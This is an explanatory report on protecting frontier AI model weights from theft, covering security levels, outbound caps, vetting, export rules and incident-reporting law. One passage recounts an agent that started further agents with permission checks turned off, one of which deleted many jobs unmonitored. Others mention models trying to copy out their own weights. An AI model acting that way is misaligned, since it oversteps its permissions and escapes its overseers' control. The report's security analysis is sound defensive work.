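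Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to reshape how an organisation works, and think some measures may need government help. In the IFP essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, proposes a national effort to reach that level. In explaining its new safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's view that level 5 was "currently not possible".

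Even if the plan works, it may be completed too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed level 5 mainly for a developer close to automating AI research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the draft's target date.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

A developer first has to find every copy of its weights. The example firm might have copies on the training cluster, the serving machines and an engineer's test server, along with old checkpoints. It could keep a master copy in central storage that logs every read, a sealed backup, and the copies its service needs. It could then delete the rest on a schedule.

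A frontier developer can't reduce its copies that far. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Claude Opus 4.6 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as the company's own service. *CloakLM* (2026) treats serving as a high-risk phase because it spreads the same unchanged file across rented machines, shared data centres and distant sites, whereas training produces new weights all the time. Central storage also has a drawback, since an intruder who breaks in finds everything in one place. It makes sense only if the developer spends the money saved by closing other storage sites on securing the central one.

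Most people who work with a model need only an interface that returns its answers, with no command to read or copy the weights. RAND considered such interfaces one reason that protecting weights is practical.

Some researchers study a model's internal computations, so they need more access than its outputs provide. Under the level 5 draft, they would have to submit code for testing and signing before it ran in an enclave, and they could not type commands there interactively. This would slow down research in which each experiment depends on the last result, including some safety research. A developer with less strict rules could let these researchers work freely on a smaller model and reserve the enclave for final experiments.

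### Limits on outgoing data

The transfer-time calculation holds only if the thief can't switch off the cap on transfer speed. An intruder with administrator rights can raise a limit set in software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for hardware that physically restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the limit holds even if every other defence has failed undetected.

A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A popular chatbot may send out more text in a day than the size of its weights, in which case any cap low enough to stop a theft would also stop the service. Level 5 avoids part of this problem because it focuses on models that a developer uses internally. The developer can also reduce outgoing data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

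For public services, researchers have proposed having a separate trusted machine rerun a sample of requests and compare the results with what the serving machine sent. A thief who hides data in the choice of words has to depart from what the model would have written, and the comparison can reveal the difference. Rounding differences between chips still leave a little room for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

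By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype of this kind on its live service. It had also started to sign all internal traffic between its models and other systems, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The same check would help against tampering because it confirms that an answer came from a particular set of weights.

### Encryption while the model runs

Confidential computing protects weights while a model runs, but Thiergart and colleagues judge that available products fall short of level 5. They want the AI chip to protect its own memory without relying on the server's main processor, to encrypt every link to other chips, and perhaps to erase its secrets if someone opens it.

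Encryption also can't stop code that has permission to use the weights from leaking them. An attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to copy the model out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware for holding weights, on the reasoning that engineers could analyse it more rigorously than a general-purpose server.

### Second approvals and vetting

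A developer can enforce two-person approval of exports by splitting the key that decrypts the file between two people, so that neither part works alone. Pairs who always work together may stop checking each other or collude. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. The lowest level requires basic background checks, and the highest requires interviews with the employee and their references, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after the person leaves. Employers can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts, and employment and privacy laws limit what they may ask. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough to protect against a state.

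AI agents need similar limits, and vetting can't provide them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the report of that name, describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered those agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. No weights were lost, but a human thief could have used the same gap. The level 5 draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider, though its first version has no measures specifically for one.

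### Buildings and cables

Capping internet traffic does not stop a thief who can enter a data centre from removing a drive or tapping a cable. The draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and two cleared people must be present. The room generally has no windows and admits no wireless devices. Shielding in the walls blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy might use to reconstruct data.

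The example firm rents its data centre, so it can't rebuild it, and protecting a modest fine-tune would hardly justify the expense. It can ask the owner for a locked cage, a record of everyone who opens it, and proof that old drives are destroyed. The most likely thieves are criminals who want customer records and competitors who want the model, so level 3 is a sensible target.

### What developers say they meet

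Anthropic publishes a detailed account of its weight security but uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). In its February risk report, it says its ASL-3 protections cover most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The ten controls it lists include limits on outbound data, second approvals, hardware security keys, hourly logins for privileged accounts and a ban on unapproved software. It excludes two kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

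ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with a grudge and such access would qualify. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insider threats, so ASL-3 as Anthropic describes it covers less than SL3, even though second approvals would hinder such an engineer. Until 14 May 2025, the explicit exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes.

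Outside estimates are consistent with that reading. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) includes Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic also concedes in its August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop states and sophisticated insiders.

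OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access removes one route for stealing weights, but a single measure doesn't establish a security level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some other developers had made no public commitment on security.

Readers can check very little of what these documents claim. According to the practitioner's commentary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten controls in August without identifying which six. This is reasonable, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker. An assessor with access could learn much more by comparing the register of copies with what is on the machines, trying to send out a dummy file the size of the weights, and looking for exports that only one person approved. Any of these tests could show that a criminal would be able to steal the weights, though none would prove that they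 are safe from a state.

### The withdrawn export rule

The US government briefly tried to control weights through trade law. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and a group of close allies. Published weights were exempt.

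The rule also restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Companies that wanted a standing approval to install large numbers of them abroad had to meet security conditions for the networks, buildings and staff at their data centres.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier.

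The licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft, because someone stealing weights would not have applied for a licence. The conditions on data centres could have helped, but they applied to exports, so they would not have covered a developer's cluster inside the United States.

### Whether the law should set a level

The remaining rules mostly do not specify a security level. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice set their own Security Goal, California requires large developers to publish a policy and follow it, and the Pentagon has yet to define the strictest tier that section 1513 calls for. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that developers could do much more to protect their models and should be required to.

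The best reason to mandate isolated networks is competition. A developer that moves its research onto one may fall behind rivals that don't, so each has reason to wait for the others. A rule that binds all of them removes that reason, at least within one country. It would also protect the many people who could be harmed by a stolen model but have no say in how the developer secures it.

Opponents of fixed lists point out that attackers adapt faster than regulators. Anthropic once tied its safety levels to lists of specific controls, then dropped the lists as "overly rigid". A developer with a better method than the listed one would have to pay for both. Strict isolation also slows research, including safety research, and a national rule wouldn't slow foreign competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level requires but decline to recommend one, because the right choice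 depends on the asset, the likely attacker and the future of AI.

A duty defined by outcome, such as the "adequate" protection in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, leaves room for better methods but is hard to enforce. A regulator can't easily tell whether defences would stop an intelligence service until one has broken in, and even then may not learn of the break-in. Secrecy makes the defences harder for the public to judge than for the regulator, which can read an unredacted report in confidence.

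The two approaches suit different levels. The measures for level 3 are familiar and similar across companies, so a law could require a register of copies, outbound caps, second approvals and hardware keys with little risk of locking in a bad design. A legal duty to reach level 5 now would require something that no developer can do and the draft standard has not finished defining. For state attackers, lawmakers could instead set an outcome and have government teams test whether developers meet it, starting with the long-term work on buildings and chips. Any mandate should also depend on what a model can do, because level 5 would bankrupt the example firm while protecting almost nothing that a foreign state wants.

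### Open weights and copying through outputs

None of this applies to published weights. RAND said that securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model, and that developers should weigh the risks before release.

Integrity still matters because an intruder who alters the file on a download site or a serving machine can harm everyone who uses that copy. A firm that serves an open-weight model unchanged can skip the vaults and outbound caps, but it needs signatures, hash checks and tight control over who may replace the file. The example firm needs both sets of controls because its fine-tuned weights are private.

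Rivals can also copy a model through its answers, which section 1512 calls model extraction and security agencies call distillation. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reported that NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this to US models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) said six companies were involved and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

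Weight security measures such as outbound caps and vaults don't stop distillation, because the attacker uses the service much as a customer does. Developers have to rely instead on checking who their customers are, spotting unusual patterns of questions, and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. According to the practitioner's commentary, Anthropic's August report warns that as developers close off distillation and other routes through their services, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

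## Proving compliance and reporting incidents

A customer can't see a developer's outbound caps or second approvals, so it needs proof that they exist. A signed statement is easy to produce but covers only what the signer knows. Technical records are harder to fake, though they include only what engineers chose to log. If somebody copies the weights anyway, the duty to report depends more on whose data the model learned from than on how capable it is. In December 2026, a US developer could have a frontier model stolen and have no duty to tell a regulator under the federal and California rules below, as long as nobody was hurt and the thief took no government information.

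### Four kinds of proof

Suppose the example firm claims that two people approve every export of its weights. It can support the claim with a statement signed by its chief executive, or with its written policy and a list of past approvals. An outside assessor can test the claim by trying to export a file with only one approval. The storage system can also produce a signed record of every read and who approved it.

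| Proof | What it catches | What it misses | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Gaps the signer knows about | Intruders and failures nobody has noticed | Up to triple damages if the statement helped to win federal money, and possible prosecution |
| Documents on request | Missing or contradictory policies, unlisted components | Rules that staff ignore in practice | The same, and the document itself becomes evidence |
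| Third-party assessment | Controls that fail when someone tests them | Machines outside the agreed scope, and changes after the visit | The same for a supplier that misleads the assessor; a dishonest assessor can lose its accreditation |
| Technical evidence | Later changes to the records, unapproved software | Events that no system recorded | The same, and a forged log is hard to explain as a mistake |

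Since OMB made attestation optional in January 2026, civilian agencies have been free to choose what proof of compliance to require. Small agencies often get the most useful evidence for their effort by requesting specific documents, such as a list of every location that holds the weights, because it is harder for a vendor to be vague in these than on a standard form.

In a common design for signed logs, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute the chain, so the firm has to send the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. If it sends the hash to its customer every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

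The chain also can't reveal a read that the storage system never logged. An assessor can look for missing entries by comparing the logged reads with the amount of data the storage hardware sent out. If the log lists three reads of a 140-gigabyte file but the hardware counted 560 gigabytes going out, one read is missing from the log.

### The MORSECORP settlement

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without checking may be liable. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

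MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle a case of this kind, and the whistleblower received $851,000. The company's Army and Air Force contracts required it to follow SP 800-171, NIST's rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Contractors score themselves against those rules, starting at 110 and subtracting points for each requirement they haven't met, to a minimum of −203. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. The company didn't correct the official figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

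The first score might have been an honest mistake, but eleven months of silence after the consultant's finding is much harder to defend. The example firm should correct an attestation as soon as its own logs show it is wrong. The 246-point gap is also a good reason for outside assessment, though one contractor's error is little evidence of how accurate most self-assessments are.

The Justice Department can bring a case over poor software security even if no break-in has occurred. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies products with security flaws in their software. The department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. An AI supplier that promises secure fine-tuning but leaves checkpoints on shared storage could face the same argument.

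The Act matters more while the Pentagon's outside CMMC assessments are on hold, because the threat of liability is now one of the few checks on the scores contractors give themselves. But enforcement is slow and usually depends on an insider coming forward. The Act also covers only claims on government money. A developer that misleads private customers about the security of its model weights may instead face liability under contract and consumer law, or California's penalties if it is large enough for SB 53 to apply.

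### Who can assess a training cluster

Accredited assessors can check compliance with some of the requirements. CMMC assessors check compliance with SP 800-171, and FedRAMP assessors test cloud services against NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. A company can hold both certificates without anyone having tested whether its model weights can be stolen. ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers whatever scope the company defines, which may leave out the training cluster, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification mainly confirms that the company has a process for managing AI risks.

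No accredited scheme appears to certify a training cluster or weight storage against a given level of attacker. RAND's security levels describe attackers and defences, but accreditation needs a test method that assessors would apply consistently, and nobody has finished one. A scheme would also need rules on access, to avoid disputes like Anthropic's objection to RAND's reported review.

Until a scheme exists, a buyer has to put together a team to assess the supplier. An accredited assessor can check login controls, logs and physical locks. The team also needs an engineer who has run a large cluster, because a general assessor may not know that traffic between processors bypasses the gateway, or where the scheduler leaves temporary copies. Penetration testers can then try to steal a dummy weights file. The buyer should set the scope of the assessment, since the supplier will be tempted to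 leave out old checkpoints.

### A copied checkpoint, hour by hour

At 9 a.m. on Monday 14 December 2026, the example firm finds that an unknown party copied a checkpoint from its rented cluster the previous Friday. The checkpoint contains the complete weights of the firm's commercial model. The firm trained the model on private customers' records and sells it to a civilian agency, the Pentagon and European companies that install it themselves.

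| Deadline | Rule | Whom to tell | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | FedRAMP incident procedures | FedRAMP and the affected agencies | Only if the incident touched the authorised service or federal data |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning | The national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Arguable |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Cyber Resilience Act, fuller notification | The same | If the early warning was due |
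| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Defence contract rules (DFARS) | The Pentagon | Only if the incident affected CUI or a system that handles it |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | EU data protection law | The data protection regulator | If the checkpoint exposes personal data |
| Saturday 19 December | EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | No, because the firm's model is not a systemic-risk model |
| Monday 21 December | GSA clause, notice of changes | The contracting officer | No, because the model's behaviour hasn't changed |
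| Tuesday 29 December | California SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, because the firm is not a frontier developer |

The 72-hour defence deadline runs from discovery. The DFARS definition of a compromise includes cases in which someone *may* have copied information to unauthorised media, so the firm can't wait for proof. The stolen model contains no CUI, so the firm has no DFARS duty unless the servers also process CUI for another job. If the thief had taken the version trained on the Pentagon's maintenance records, the duty would almost certainly apply, so whether a theft is reportable can depend on the model's training data.

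A firm that reports an incident must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, in case the Pentagon wants to examine them. This is difficult on a rented cluster, where the owner may clear each server's memory before the next customer's job. The firm therefore needs the owner to agree, before any incident, to preserve evidence.

For the civilian agency, the GSA clause's seven-day notice covers only harmful changes to the model, and theft doesn't change the model. Will mentions no deadline for reporting stolen weights. If the firm had trained the model on agency records, the checkpoint might contain government data, so the firm should call the contracting officer the same day and check the contract for a separate breach term.

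The Cyber Resilience Act is the hardest to apply. A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in its product and any "severe incident", which includes one that can harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions. The copied file came from the firm's cluster, not from a customer's installation, so the firm could argue that the installed product is as secure as it was on Thursday. But someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, or try to extract training data, and then use what they find against every installation. The act's introduction mentions incidents in a manufacturer's development process that raise the risk to users. An early warning needs little detail, so the firm should probably send one. If the incident counts as severe, a final report is due within a month of Thursday's notification.

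Whether data protection law applies to a theft of model weights depends on what personal data the thief could recover from them. A firm that processes records on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then has 72 hours to notify the regulator. Nobody can determine in that time how many records an attacker could extract from the weights, so a cautious firm would assume that some are recoverable and tell its customers promptly. US states have their own rules on breaches of personal data, with different deadlines.

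Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The usual deadline for reporting one that involves a high-risk system is 15 days. A theft alone does not meet this definition, though the loss of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights.

### The same theft at a frontier developer

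The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the act's definition of a serious incident. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a systemic-risk model, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. This is the clearest deadline for reporting weight theft in any of these instruments. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that Article 55 covers only incidents that meet the act's definition.

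California's law counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline would apply if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly for espionage.

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The bill that passed in June 2025 made the theft of model weights reportable if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers should check whether a theft without injuries still counts under the later text, and whether it counts under the Illinois act.

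### CIRCIA is still waiting

A general US rule could fill part of this gap. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, directs CISA to require incident reports from companies in important sectors. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. CISA had already missed its October 2025 deadline. Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

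Whether the rule will cover AI developers remains open. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the final rule's text isn't public and lists its scope as an unsettled question. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered companies of any size that supply software to the federal government, including the example firm. It would also have made a substantial loss of confidentiality reportable, and losing a full copy of a company's main product seems to qualify. However, many commenters asked for a narrower rule, and CISA may have agreed.

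Mascellino writes that, for now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form that includes a question about insider involvement. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure. The example firm has good reason to use the form, because CISA may recognise the attacker from another victim's report.

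### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering several proposals that would require AI companies to report more. None had become law by 8 December 2026.

The most detailed incident-reporting proposal is S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026 and the Senate referred to its Armed Services Committee. Companies that supply the Pentagon with a frontier model would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of weights, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data, checkpoints or evaluation systems. They would have seven days to report backdoors, other serious vulnerabilities, and worrying behaviour by a model. These requirements would apply even if no one was hurt and the model contained no controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Pentagon would pass each report to NSA's AI Security Center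 and Cyber Command, among others, and notify the armed services committees within seven days.

The bill also covers "credible evidence" of attempted theft, and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. Large developers face constant intrusion attempts, so the attempted-theft provision could produce too many reports unless the Pentagon's guidance sets a sensible threshold. New contracts would include the reporting clause 30 days after enactment, but the guidance would not be due until day 90.

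Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who can access the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that their submissions are still accurate and complete.

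The repeated certification would help because an annual assessment soon goes out of date. A company that knowingly signed a false certification could also face a False Claims Act case, as MORSECORP did. But the seven-day reporting period would start only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a slow internal review could delay a report for weeks. S.4656 partly avoids this by also counting behaviour that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

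In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth "up to" $200 million each with four frontier companies, according to Vincent. Those contracts would exceed the $100 million threshold if the final rules count the contract ceiling, but some might not if the rules count only money spent. The example firm would fall outside this bill, and also outside S.4656 unless the Secretary of Defense designated its model as a frontier model.

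A third proposal, Section 1501 of a May draft of the defence policy bill, would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. The draft was published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It defines an incident by what an AI system does, such as causing unintended harm or operating outside its approved limits. A stolen checkpoint doesn't fit that definition, although the flaw that let the thief in might count as a reportable vulnerability. Reports would have to be "prompt", with no limit in hours. The draft would also protect contractors and subcontractors from losing work solely because they reported in good faith, which might encourage companies to disclose problems they now keep quiet.

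The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The House released its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme on automated tools for managing the security of AI systems' data. Such tools typically find where sensitive files are and who can open them, so they could help keep a register of copies. A committee draft from May is a poor guide to the incident programme, so suppliers should look for it in the act that Congress finally passes.

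Two other bills address related problems. A House bill from June would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). An October bill would have NIST develop guidance against distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). S.4656 might also cover some distillation, because it applies to foreign adversaries' deceptive attempts to obtain intellectual property related to a model, not only the weights file.

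### Why so few thefts are public

There is no confirmed public case of an intruder stealing a frontier developer's weights, and the best-documented thefts involve methods rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. Ding pasted text from the files into a notes app on a company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped avoid detection. A jury in California convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026, and these details are public because prosecutors had to prove them in court.

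OpenAI handled a smaller theft privately. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where staff discussed their work and stole details of the company's technology. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees in April 2023 but had not informed the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer information and seemed to be a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They may well have been right about the intruder, but no outsider could check.

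A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a developer with poor logs may never discover the theft. A developer that does discover it may have no duty to report it, and publicity could alarm customers and investors or reveal to the thief what investigators know. Even mandatory reports usually stay confidential, which encourages companies to be frank with officials but means that other developers learn about an attack only if an agency warns them.

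The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare. If each theft had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 55% chance that 30 thefts had produced no public case. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has the data to measure the actual rate. A confidential count of thefts and attempts, published yearly without company names, would give insurers and lawmakers better evidence.
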